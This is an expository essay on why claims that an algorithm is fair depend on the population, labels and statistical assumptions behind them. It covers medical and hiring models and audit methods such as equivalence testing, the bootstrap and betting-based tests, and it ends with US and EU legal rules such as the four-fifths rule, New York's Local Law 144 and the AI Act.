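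Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. On other US cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 per cent between age groups, so an auditor could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 per cent.

None of the three conditions for carrying over a verdict held, because the Colombian and US data differed in several ways. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the United States. Some medical conditions were more common than among US patients of the same age and sex, and others were less common. The number of photographs also differed. For older women with one type of skin growth, the median was five in Colombia and three in the United States.

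In another experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used data from a single medical centre. They trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict from the first 24 hours whether a stay would exceed three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 per cent in both types of unit, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units and better than others in the cardiac units. A report that gave only the size of the gap would omit this reversal.

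A later study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), examines models that may infer a patient's demographic group from an image and use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. It covers radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, with six chest X-ray data sets from around the world, and measures fairness separately on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. One measurement can't replace the other, because a shortcut that works at one hospital can cause errors at another. If a disease affects 30 per cent of older and 10 per cent of younger patients at one hospital, a model that raises the score of anyone who looks old will do well there. At a hospital where the disease affects 20 per cent of both groups, the same shortcut will produce false alarms for older patients and missed cases among younger ones.

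Few medical models are tested this way. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that validation at several outside sites is still uncommon and that studies often under-report results for subgroups.

Causal definitions of fairness also depend on who is in the data. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires a prediction to be the same as it would have been if the person had been born, say, a different sex. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine its use on US law school data. The usual models imply that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average resemble the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied, for instance because others would have discouraged them from a career in law.

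The same assumption can treat disabled applicants badly. If a disability halves the hours a person can study, someone who has it and still earns the grades to apply is probably exceptional, but the model compares this person with an average applicant who has no disability. Fawkes and colleagues trace the problem to selection, since an assumption that is plausible for everyone born in a country can be false for the people who end up in a dataset.

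### Language models and changed prompts

An employer can ask a large language model to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. Researchers test such a model by giving it the same CV under different names. Qualifications are then the same in every group, so a gap in recommendations can't reflect a difference in base rates.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models that looked unbiased with a bare prompt became biased when the prompt included realistic context, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The models then tended to favour Black and female applicants.

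An instruction to be selective could increase the measured gap between groups even if a model's underlying preferences stayed the same. Suppose a model gives one group a small bonus. If the prompt leads it to accept 98 of every 100 CVs, the bonus can matter for at most two of them, and a test will show almost no gap. If the prompt limits it to the top tenth, many more candidates are close to the cutoff, and the same bonus decides some of those cases.

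Whether a prompt is part of the predictor or part of the data depends on whether we are judging an employer's use of a model or the model as a product. If an employer writes one prompt and uses it for every applicant, the model and prompt together are the predictor, and a test with another prompt is a test of another predictor. In that case, the result of Karvonen and Marks shows that researchers had tested the wrong predictor, and they can fix this by using the employer's own prompt. For the company that sells the model, however, prompts are part of the data, because thousands of customers will write their own. Any claim it makes that its model is fair in hiring therefore depends on an assumption about what customers will write.

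### Accuracy is fragile too

Someone could object that none of this distinguishes fairness from accuracy. Models lose accuracy when they are used on data from another state or year, and people still call accuracy a property of a model.

The comparison is sound, and label errors strengthen it. Fogliato and colleagues also examined how well COMPAS ranks defendants, measured by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. That probability is about 0.69 for both races. If 12 per cent of white defendants were undetected reoffenders, the true figure for them could be anywhere from 0.51, hardly better than guessing, to 0.84.

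Such figures don't make accuracy an assumption, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that fairness belongs to the algorithm alone. Engineers who report that a model is 85 per cent accurate normally name the test data, and a reader who wants to use the model elsewhere knows to ask whether the figure still holds. By the same standard, a report that a model satisfies Independence should name the population, and a report that it satisfies Separation or Sufficiency should name both the population and the label.

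An accuracy figure also can't replace a fairness test when the population changes. In Ding and colleagues' data, accuracy fell over time while the racial gap stayed the same. The reverse could easily happen in Norton and Sutton. If people with the same income repay equally often in both towns, the rule may be about as accurate in Sutton as in Norton and still approve half as many women.

### What designers could have repaired

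A changed verdict may reveal a fault in the predictor or only a difference in the data. One way to tell which is to ask whether the designers could have done better for the people affected, using information they had or could have collected. The designers who chose the cost label could have, because the hospital already had the diagnoses. So could a company that tested its hiring model with a prompt it never meant to use. The income rule in Sutton does not have this fault, because it treats a given income the same way in both towns and the gap comes from what women in Sutton earn. The bank may still have good reason to change the rule, but that reason will be a view about who should get credit.

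The skin model falls between these cases. Its designers couldn't change how Colombian patients differ from American ones, but they could have trained it on more varied images. If real images are scarce, synthetic ones may help. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used image generators to add synthetic examples of under-represented conditions and groups to the training data.

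Designers need to know how bias got into their data before they can choose a remedy, and they may not be able to learn this from the data alone. Besides label errors, Wick and colleagues simulated training data in which positively labelled members of one group were disproportionately missing. Two standard fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which equalised predictions on a large set of people without labels, stayed close to equal rates throughout, because the simulation had left that set undistorted. *How to be fair?* (2024) finds that reweighing, which gives some training cases more influence than others, corrects for missing people but not for wrong labels.

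More data of the same kind often does not close the gap between groups. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on about 50,000 people from the 1994 survey with one trained on about 1.6 million from the 2018 survey. The older model correctly identified 58.0 per cent of White and 46.5 per cent of Black people who earned more than $50,000. The newer one identified 66.5 and 51.7 per cent, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. Nobody can predict a person's income perfectly from ten census answers, and while base rates differ, someone has to decide how to divide the remaining errors between the groups. In face recognition, by contrast, enough pictures could in principle reduce errors to zero for everybody.

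## What a fairness audit can establish

An auditor may know exactly which criterion, label and population a bank's claim refers to, and still have only a finite set of records to check it with. Suppose the auditor has the records of 250 men and 250 women who applied last year. The bank approved 125 of the men and 100 of the women, or 50 and 40 per cent, so the ratio between the rates is exactly 0.8. An auditor could use these figures for three kinds of conclusion:

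- A count of decisions already made: the bank approved these women at 0.8 times the rate of these men. The records have to be complete and correct, but nothing has to be random.
- An inference from a sample to a population: women's approval rate was lower among all 50,000 people who applied last year. To say this, the auditor needs the 500 to be a random sample of the 50,000.
- A forecast of future decisions: women's rate will be lower next year too. The auditor now has to assume stability as well, meaning that next year's applicants and the bank's program will resemble last year's.

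Counts of past decisions can serve as evidence in court. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a program that the tax authorities had used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The investigators had only tables of past decisions and could not query the program, but *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that their comparison was used as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

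A forecast is far less certain, even if nothing changes, because chance affects both last year's gap and the gap among next year's 500 applicants. If all the decisions are independent, a 95 per cent prediction interval for next year's gap runs from women ahead by 2 percentage points to men ahead by 22.

### Applicants who arrive in batches

To go beyond the count, auditors usually compare the gap with its standard error. If men and women had the same underlying approval rate, the best estimate of it would be 45 per cent, since the bank approved 225 of the 500. The standard error of the gap is then

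√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.0445.

The observed gap of 0.10 divided by this standard error gives z ≈ 2.25. If the approval rates were equal and the decisions independent, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore statistically significant at the conventional 5 per cent level, and the auditor reports that the bank approves men and women at different rates.

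Now suppose that the applications came in batches of ten people of the same sex, perhaps because employers forward them and most local workplaces employ mainly men or mainly women. One loan officer handles each batch, and some officers are more generous than others. The correlation between any two decisions in a batch is weak, at 0.1, so if one person is approved, the chance that another is approved rises from 45 to about 50 per cent.

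If the decisions were independent, the number of approvals in a batch would have a variance of 10σ², where σ² is the variance of a single decision. The correlation adds 0.1σ² for each of the 90 ordered pairs of people in the batch, so the variance is 10σ² + 9σ² = 19σ², or 1.9 times as much. For batches of m people with correlation ρ, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.38, to 0.061, and z falls to about 1.63.

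The gap is no longer significant, although the bank made the same 500 decisions. The verdict depended on the independence assumption, and a table of approvals by sex would be the same in both cases. An auditor who knows the order of the applications could look for batches, but might well miss such weak dependence, as in Berk and Freedman's probation example.

An auditor can sometimes ensure independence rather than assume it. If the bank has a file of 50,000 finished decisions and the auditor picks 500 of them with a random-number generator, the usual formula is valid regardless of how the applicants arrived, because the only randomness comes from the selection. Derr and Williamson complain that no textbook explains precisely what process "drawn independently" refers to when data come from the world. In this audit, that process is the random selection. But the sample supports a conclusion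 only about those 50,000 decisions, and if the auditor picks 50 whole batches instead of 500 people, the factor of 1.9 applies again.

Auditors who pool their results also have to choose whether to put records back after querying them. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), each auditor holds a different set of records and queries 300 of them per round. If the auditors put records back, a small set counts as much as a large one throughout the audit, and the pooled estimate never reaches the true gap when the sets differ. If they don't, the small sets run out while the large ones keep contributing, and the estimate ends at the true gap.

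To measure Separation or Sufficiency, an auditor also needs labels, which are often expensive. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use a small labelled set to estimate the missing labels in a large unlabelled one. In an audit of health records and another of medical images, this cut the variance of the fairness estimates by about half, as doubling the number of labelled records would.

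### Pass, fail or not enough information

An auditor who finds z = 1.63 has not shown that the bank is fair. The test can miss a real disparity in a small sample, and it will flag a trivial one in a very large sample. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, therefore recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to establish that two medicines have nearly the same effect. The auditor fixes a tolerance in advance and calculates a confidence interval for the disparity. The firm passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

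For our 500 applicants, a 90 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.68 to 0.94 if the decisions are independent, and from 0.64 to 1.00 if they came in batches. Both intervals include 0.8, so with a tolerance of 0.8 the verdict is "insufficient information" either way. This seems to describe the evidence better than "significant" or "not significant". Even a bank that really approves 45 per cent of both groups needs about 530 independent applicants from each group to have a nine in ten chance of passing, or about 1,000 from each if they arrive in batches.

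Assuming independence can also cause an audit to miss a disparity. Huang and Hooker examined car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry, at addresses in 923 zip codes. To find out whether a rating factor stands in for race, auditors fit a statistical model to the prices with and without an indicator for mostly non-white zip codes, then compare the factor's two coefficients. Both estimates come from the same prices, so they tend to err in the same direction. The standard formula treats them as independent and therefore overstates the standard error of their difference. If each has a standard error of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.45, but the standard formula gives 1.41.

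With the standard formula, Huang and Hooker flagged none of the 34 companies. With their corrected formula, the shift was significant for all 34 and exceeded their 10 per cent threshold for 16. The correction still assumes that the zip codes are independent draws, which is doubtful for neighbouring places with similar roads and claims. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any insurer.

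### Auditing many groups at once

Testing many groups can produce false alarms by chance. An auditor who tests 50 groups at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three even if the predictor treats all 50 alike. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, separate two tasks. To certify a predictor, the auditor bounds the disparity in every group, and all the bounds must hold at the same time. To flag groups, the auditor lists those with a serious disparity and may tolerate a few mistakes, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a false certificate.

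For certification they use the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result varies by resampling the data:

1. Make a new file of the same size by drawing from the audit records with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity in the new file is from the disparity in the real one, with an adjustment for the size of the group. Note the largest deviation in any group.
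3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Find the deviation that only 5 per cent of the repetitions exceeded, and use it to set the margin of error for every group.

The margin comes from the worst group in each repetition, so it covers all groups at once. It also accounts for overlaps between groups, such as women and women under 25. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with 200 records, bounds that should have held 90 per cent of the time held 81 to 87 per cent of the time.

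For flagging, Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a disparity at least as large as the one observed if the true disparity were within the tolerance. The auditor then ranks the groups by p-value, smallest first. With 50 groups and a permitted rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.002 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.002 with each rank. The auditor flags the last group in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, along with every group ranked before it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers another way to do both tasks.

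Cherian and Candès audited the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, with groups formed from race, sex and age. They flagged nearly every group of people under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above the average. Among black defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young, which an audit by race alone would have missed. They also certified, with 90 per cent confidence, that black defendants with a high-risk rating were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same rating. Positive predictive value was low for women, especially white women under 25.

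A fairness audit's conclusions depend on i.i.d. records that the designers did not use for training. If people arrived in batches, resampling them one at a time would break up the batches and make the margins of error too small. An auditor who knew about the batches could resample whole batches instead.

### Auditing by betting

An ordinary test also requires the auditor to fix the number of records in advance. An auditor who checks z after every hundred applicants and stops as soon as it passes 1.96 will raise false alarms far more than 5 per cent of the time, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. But an auditor who monitors a bank wants to check often and step in early.

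Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with a gambler like the one in Derr and Williamson's later work, who now bets on whether the bank approves men more often than women. The gambler starts with €1. In each round the bank decides on one man and one woman. Before seeing the decisions, the gambler chooses a number λ between −½ and ½, positive to bet on the man and negative to bet on the woman. With m and w equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

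1 + λ(m − w).

With λ = 0.2, the wealth grows by 20 per cent if only the man gets a yes, shrinks by 20 per cent if only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. If both have the same chance of a yes, the average multiplier is 1 whatever λ is, so no strategy can be expected to make money. The auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches €20.

Jean Ville proved the theorem that lets the auditor check the results at any time. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with €1, bet that a fair bank is unfair, and stop if they reach €20. On average they will still have €1,000 in total. Since nobody can have less than nothing, on average at most 50 of them can reach €20. If the auditor raises the alarm at €20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long the audit runs and however often the auditor checks.

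Because of this protection, the test needs more data to detect a gap. With approval rates of 50 and 40 per cent and independent decisions, the man alone gets a yes in 30 per cent of rounds and the woman alone in 20 per cent. The best fixed bet is then λ = 0.2, and the gambler's wealth takes about 300 rounds to reach €20. If our 250 men and 250 women formed pairs in these proportions, the gambler would win 75 times and lose 50 times and finish with 1.2⁷⁵ × 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ €12.40. This suggests a gap but falls short of the €20 needed for an alarm, although z was 2.25 on the same decisions. In practice nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with λ = 0 and adjust it after each round. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. With rates of 46 and 44 per cent, even the best fixed bet needs more than 7,000 rounds.

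Betting also requires a weaker independence assumption: at a fair bank, the next man and the next woman must have the same chance of approval, given all earlier decisions. Same-group batches violate even this, because a gambler who has just seen a generous officer approve several men has good reason to bet that the next man will be approved. When decisions from one group accumulate, Chugg and colleagues average them into a single bet. An auditor could extend the idea by waiting for a complete batch of each sex and betting once on the difference between their approval rates. The 500 applicants then provide only 25 bets, and a gambler who sets λ at ½ each time would typically finish with about €2.50, which is weak evidence, like the z of 1.63.

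The 5 per cent limit on false alarms holds even if approval rates fall in a recession or the bank retrains its program, as long as the two groups' rates remain equal at every step. If the rates separate at some point and stay apart by at least a fixed amount, the alarm will eventually sound. Chugg and colleagues give no such guarantee for a gap that opens and closes again, although a long enough one will usually set off the alarm. An alarm means only that the rates have not been equal throughout. To conclude that they will differ next year, the auditor needs the stability assumption again.

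In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) study how to combine bets on many groups. The standard method raises an alarm only when the richest of k gamblers reaches k times the usual €20, which is €400 for 20 groups. An auditor can instead average the gamblers' wealth or multiply it. If all 20 have only €1.20, the product is about 38, enough for an alarm, while the richest gambler is far short of €400. But if one gambler has €410 and the other 19 have 50 cents each, the product is almost zero, while the average is about €21, which is enough. Bharti and colleagues combine the two rules to get a test that is reasonably fast in both situations. Multiplying is safe only when the groups' records are independent, because with overlapping groups, such as women and people over 50, it would count some decisions twice.

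### New data and new training runs

An audit on the training data can be badly misleading. Suppose the bank sets separate cut-offs for men and women so that it approves exactly 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women in that data. The gap in approval rates is zero by construction, but the cut-offs partly reflect chance variation among those 200 people. As an estimate of the gap among applicants in general, that zero has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

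In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks trained on the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, made less fair predictions on new data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. This happened with ordinary training and with three methods meant to improve fairness. Some of these methods reduced the difference slightly, but others increased it, in some cases to twice its size under ordinary training.

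Laakom and colleagues also prove upper limits on the average difference. The limits are looser when the model depends heavily on its particular training records and when one group is much smaller than the other. They depend on the group sizes n₀ and n₁ through the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), which is about 0.04 for two groups of 50 but 0.09 for groups of 90 and 10. The limits hold only for i.i.d. data, so they don't cover a model used on a different population.

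Even with the same data and the same code, training can produce models with different disparities between groups. Neural network training starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census records. The gap in error rates between men and women varied widely from run to run, while overall performance hardly changed. The order of the data was the main cause. When they kept it fixed and changed only the starting numbers, most of the variation disappeared.

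Ganesh and colleagues trace unstable disparities between groups to those with few members in the data, whose predictions change most easily during training. The disparity even jumped from one pass through the data to the next within a single run. The researchers could raise or lower it, with little effect on accuracy, by choosing the order of the data for just one pass. A company could do the same, or train 50 models and submit the one with the smallest disparity. That disparity would be small partly because of luck on the test data, so an auditor should measure it again on fresh records.

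An audit of one trained model therefore covers only that model, not the procedure that produced it. If the bank retrains every month, the auditor has to test each new model or study how much the gap varies across many training runs. The variation also matters to applicants, because whether they get a loan may depend on the random seed. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects this variation with legal rules against arbitrary decisions.

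Statisticians can also examine the data without the predictor. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates the fairness of the process that generates the data, with a margin of error. A bank could use such methods to test whether repayment is independent of gender among its applicants. Derr and Williamson call this kind of independence a modelling assumption, but here the analyst treats it as a hypothesis that the data may refute.

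### Conclusions that no audit supports

No audit can show that a bank's decisions are fair to every possible group, because the people it refused are themselves a group. Cherian and Candès's method can audit infinitely many groups, such as all those defined by age ranges, but only if the collection of groups has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from Vapnik's theorem. The collection of all possible groups does not meet this condition.

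To rule out fairness gerrymandering, an auditor has to test small groups, which is hard. Suppose the bank refuses all five women over 70 who apply. If each had a 40 per cent chance of approval and the decisions were independent, all five would still be refused about 8 per cent of the time. The auditor can report the five refusals, but cannot infer much from them about how the bank treats such women in general.

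No finite record can establish a limiting frequency in von Mises's sense. If the auditor assumes that decisions are independent and approval rates are stable, the record can rule out gaps above a certain size, but it can't distinguish a gap of zero from one too small to detect. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would take about three million pairs of applicants, even with the best betting strategy. Certifying that men and women will be approved equally often in the long run therefore always requires a modelling assumption, while counting last year's approvals does not.

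### Records chosen by the audited party

Even a count fails if the bank decides which records the auditor sees. Suppose the bank hands over the files of all 250 men but only 200 of the 250 women, leaving out 50 women it refused. The auditor then finds that the bank approved half of each group, 100 of 200 women and 125 of 250 men. The ratio is 1, z is 0, and no statistical method can recover the missing records from these files.

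Zaccour and colleagues note that auditors mostly get data on terms set by the organisation they are auditing. They simulated audits in which the data are merely scarce, using records of about 26,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. In one case with a true gap of 7 percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 per cent of samples of 500. Simple random sampling alone would produce this error in only about 1 and 6 per cent of samples, respectively. The higher figures probably reflect the simulation's design, which also varied the split between training and audit records and resampled the data. Even so, an organisation that hands over a few hundred records can look cooperative without revealing a moderate disparity.

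Removing details can also mislead auditors. When the auditors had to run the model themselves, losing a single important detail was enough to mislead them, although losing unimportant ones made no difference. They usually got reliable results from tables of totals with random noise added to protect privacy, except when the samples were small or the noise was very strong.

Some records are incomplete even though nobody has hidden anything. A bank, for example, has repayment labels only for the people it approved. An auditor can still check Independence, which doesn't depend on those labels. For criteria that do, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers predicting the missing labels with another model, but that model's errors may make existing biases worse. People may also decline to state their gender or ethnicity. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic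 Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), how this information goes missing affects both the disparities an audit finds and the remedy it recommends.

One response is to let auditors choose which profiles to submit to a company's model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe an auditor who uses the model's outputs to choose what to submit next. The auditor looks for comparisons between members of different groups that reveal a disparity, and does not need to reconstruct the whole model, which the company may want to keep secret. A version of the method still works if the company falsifies some outputs to hide unfairness, as long as it falsifies each comparison with a probability below one half.

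Queries reveal only how the model treats a given profile, but the size of a disparity also depends on how many people have that profile. Ajarra and Basu therefore give their auditor a pool of profiles drawn from the population. If the bank supplies the pool, it can leave out the kinds of women it tends to refuse, and truthful answers to every query will not correct the omission.

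## What a claim that an algorithm is fair must state

US judges compared official decisions with a random draw long before anyone audited a predictor. In 1972 a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican American, who argued that the county discriminated against Mexican Americans in choosing grand jurors. A judge appointed a few commissioners, who listed up to 20 residents instead of drawing names by lot. The judge then questioned those who came to court about their qualifications.

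In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court calculated how many Mexican Americans the county would have summoned by lottery. They made up 79.1 per cent of the population, so about 688 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years would have been Mexican American. The actual number was 339. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

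This calculation involves both kinds of randomness from the penguin example. The Court tested the hypothesis that selection was random relative to ancestry and rejected it. The formula it used assumes that the 870 selections were independent of one another, which is doubtful because the same few commissioners wrote each list. The assumption hardly matters here, because even if everyone on each list of 20 had come from the same group, the standard deviation would be only √20, or about 4.5, times as large, and the shortfall would still exceed six standard deviations.

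The Court stated some of its other assumptions in footnotes. It took the 79.1 per cent from the 1970 census and assumed the share had been the same throughout the 11 years, because the 1960 census had no separate figures. The State suggested that differences in schooling explained the gap. Among people over 25 with some schooling, 65 per cent were Mexican American. Even with that figure, the probability of such a gap was below 1 in 10⁵⁰. The Court preferred not to rely on this calculation because no lower court had tested its assumptions.

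### The labour market around St. Louis

Later that year, the same method gave different results depending on the choice of population. The federal government had sued a suburban school district in Missouri, where 15 of the 405 teachers hired over two years were black. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court gave two calculations. If the labour market included the city of St. Louis, 15.4 per cent of available teachers were black, so random hiring would have produced about 62 black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the share was 5.7 per cent, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

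The district wanted to leave the city out because the city's schools were trying to keep a teaching staff that was half black, which might have drawn black teachers away from the suburbs. Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that a third of the district's new teachers lived in the city when it hired them. The majority sent the case back to the trial court to settle the question and observed that what hiring figures prove "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared."

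Meier, Sacks and Zabell (1984) argue in *What Happened in Hazelwood* that a binomial test is unsatisfactory on its own because many of its assumptions do not fit employment. Employers do not hire at random from a labour market, and a larger dataset does not correct for this. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received about 2.4 million replies to an election poll and predicted that Roosevelt would lose with 43 per cent of the vote, but he won with 62 per cent.

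They prefer the 80 per cent rule, also called the four-fifths rule, which in their reading requires a significant difference and also a ratio below 0.8. Court cases in their notes show how far the two conditions can diverge:

| Case | Black applicants who passed or were hired | White applicants who passed or were hired | Ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore v. Southwestern Bell | 248 of 277 (89.5%) | 453 of 469 (96.6%) | 0.93 | Yes |
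| Jackson v. Nassau County | 40 of 55 (72.7%) | 99 of 113 (87.6%) | 0.83 | Yes |
| Cormier v. P.P.G. Industries | 24 of 1,050 (2.3%) | 86 of 2,499 (3.4%) | 0.66 | No |

Under the combined rule, none of the three employers has a case to answer. The ratio keeps large employers from being faulted for trivial differences, but someone still has to decide whose rates to compare, which was the problem in Hazelwood.

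### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that the selection method is related to the job. In machine learning terms, the first step tests for Independence with a tolerance, and the second asks about validity. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, considers the second step essential for AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

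The rule's assumption about data is that applicants from different groups would succeed about equally often if the selection method were sound. Recruitment can make this assumption false. The police department in Washington, D.C., once urged black residents to take its entrance test even if they doubted they would pass. Meier, Sacks and Zabell point out that the pass rate among black applicants then fell, as it would after such a campaign even if the test had not changed.

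The same tolerance also allows different gaps in different settings. In Greiner's example in *The 80% Rule, Part II*, a company that hires 90 per cent of male applicants can hire as few as 72 per cent of female applicants and stay within the limit, a gap of 18 percentage points. If it hires only 5 per cent of men, it can hire as few as 4 per cent of women, a gap of one point.

The result can change when an auditor counts refusals instead of acceptances. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), an employer turned away 174 of 3,282 black applicants and 118 of 5,206 white applicants because of past convictions. 94.7 per cent of black applicants and 97.7 per cent of white applicants passed this screen, a ratio of 0.97, which easily meets the four-fifths standard. But the employer rejected black applicants at more than twice the rate of white applicants, and the court ruled against it.

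### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist decisions on hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not bar an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.3.

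Auditors normally use historical data, which may come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few historical records, an auditor may use test data and explain where they came from. An employer can learn about its own applicants from pooled records only if applicants are similar across employers. Applicants differed between Norton and Sutton, so the same income rule satisfied Independence in Norton and failed it in Sutton. The law also allows a year between audits, which is reasonable only if the tool and the applicants change little in that time.

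For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 140 of them are men, women's interview rate is 0.43 times men's. The published ratio doesn't show this difference because it is calculated at the median, not at the employer's cut-off.

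Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audit reports and 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer may decide that its tool doesn't assist decisions enough for the law to apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

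### Representative data in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets standards for data but has no impact ratio. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems, including programs for recruitment and credit scoring, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people the provider intends the system to be used on and the places where they live or work.

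Data can only be "representative" of a specified population, so the duty assumes that a provider can say in advance who the system will be used on. Meeting the duty doesn't guarantee any of the three fairness criteria. Even if the bank's original 200 applicants represented its customers perfectly, the predictor would still approve 55 men and 45 women. Representative records can also be of the wrong thing, as when a hospital needed to know about illness but used records of medical costs.

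Another clause of Article 10 deals with that danger by requiring providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Of all these rules, this clause comes closest to Derr and Williamson's view. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment and credit systems to December 2027 at the latest.

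### Disparate impact in the United States

Disparate-impact law covers practices that burden a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. In employment, it is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on it as far as possible, and the EEOC has decided to end investigations based on it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases.

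On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of Title VII, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent.

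Title VII remains in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under the statute. However, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. No final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described this plan, and the EEOC's summary left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. So in practice, an applicant who suspects that a hiring program has a disparate impact has to find a lawyer, because the federal agency will not investigate.

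Evidence may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, which give it data on the race and sex of workforces. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports the view that these data can help both sides in a lawsuit, and adds that some state laws may still require employers to collect them. An employer that defends itself by arguing for a different comparison, as the Missouri school district did, needs such data as much as its accusers do.

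### What developers claim

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits, so "passed" has no clear meaning when a vendor advertises that its hiring software has passed one. The claim also omits the software version, the applicants and groups covered, and the date.

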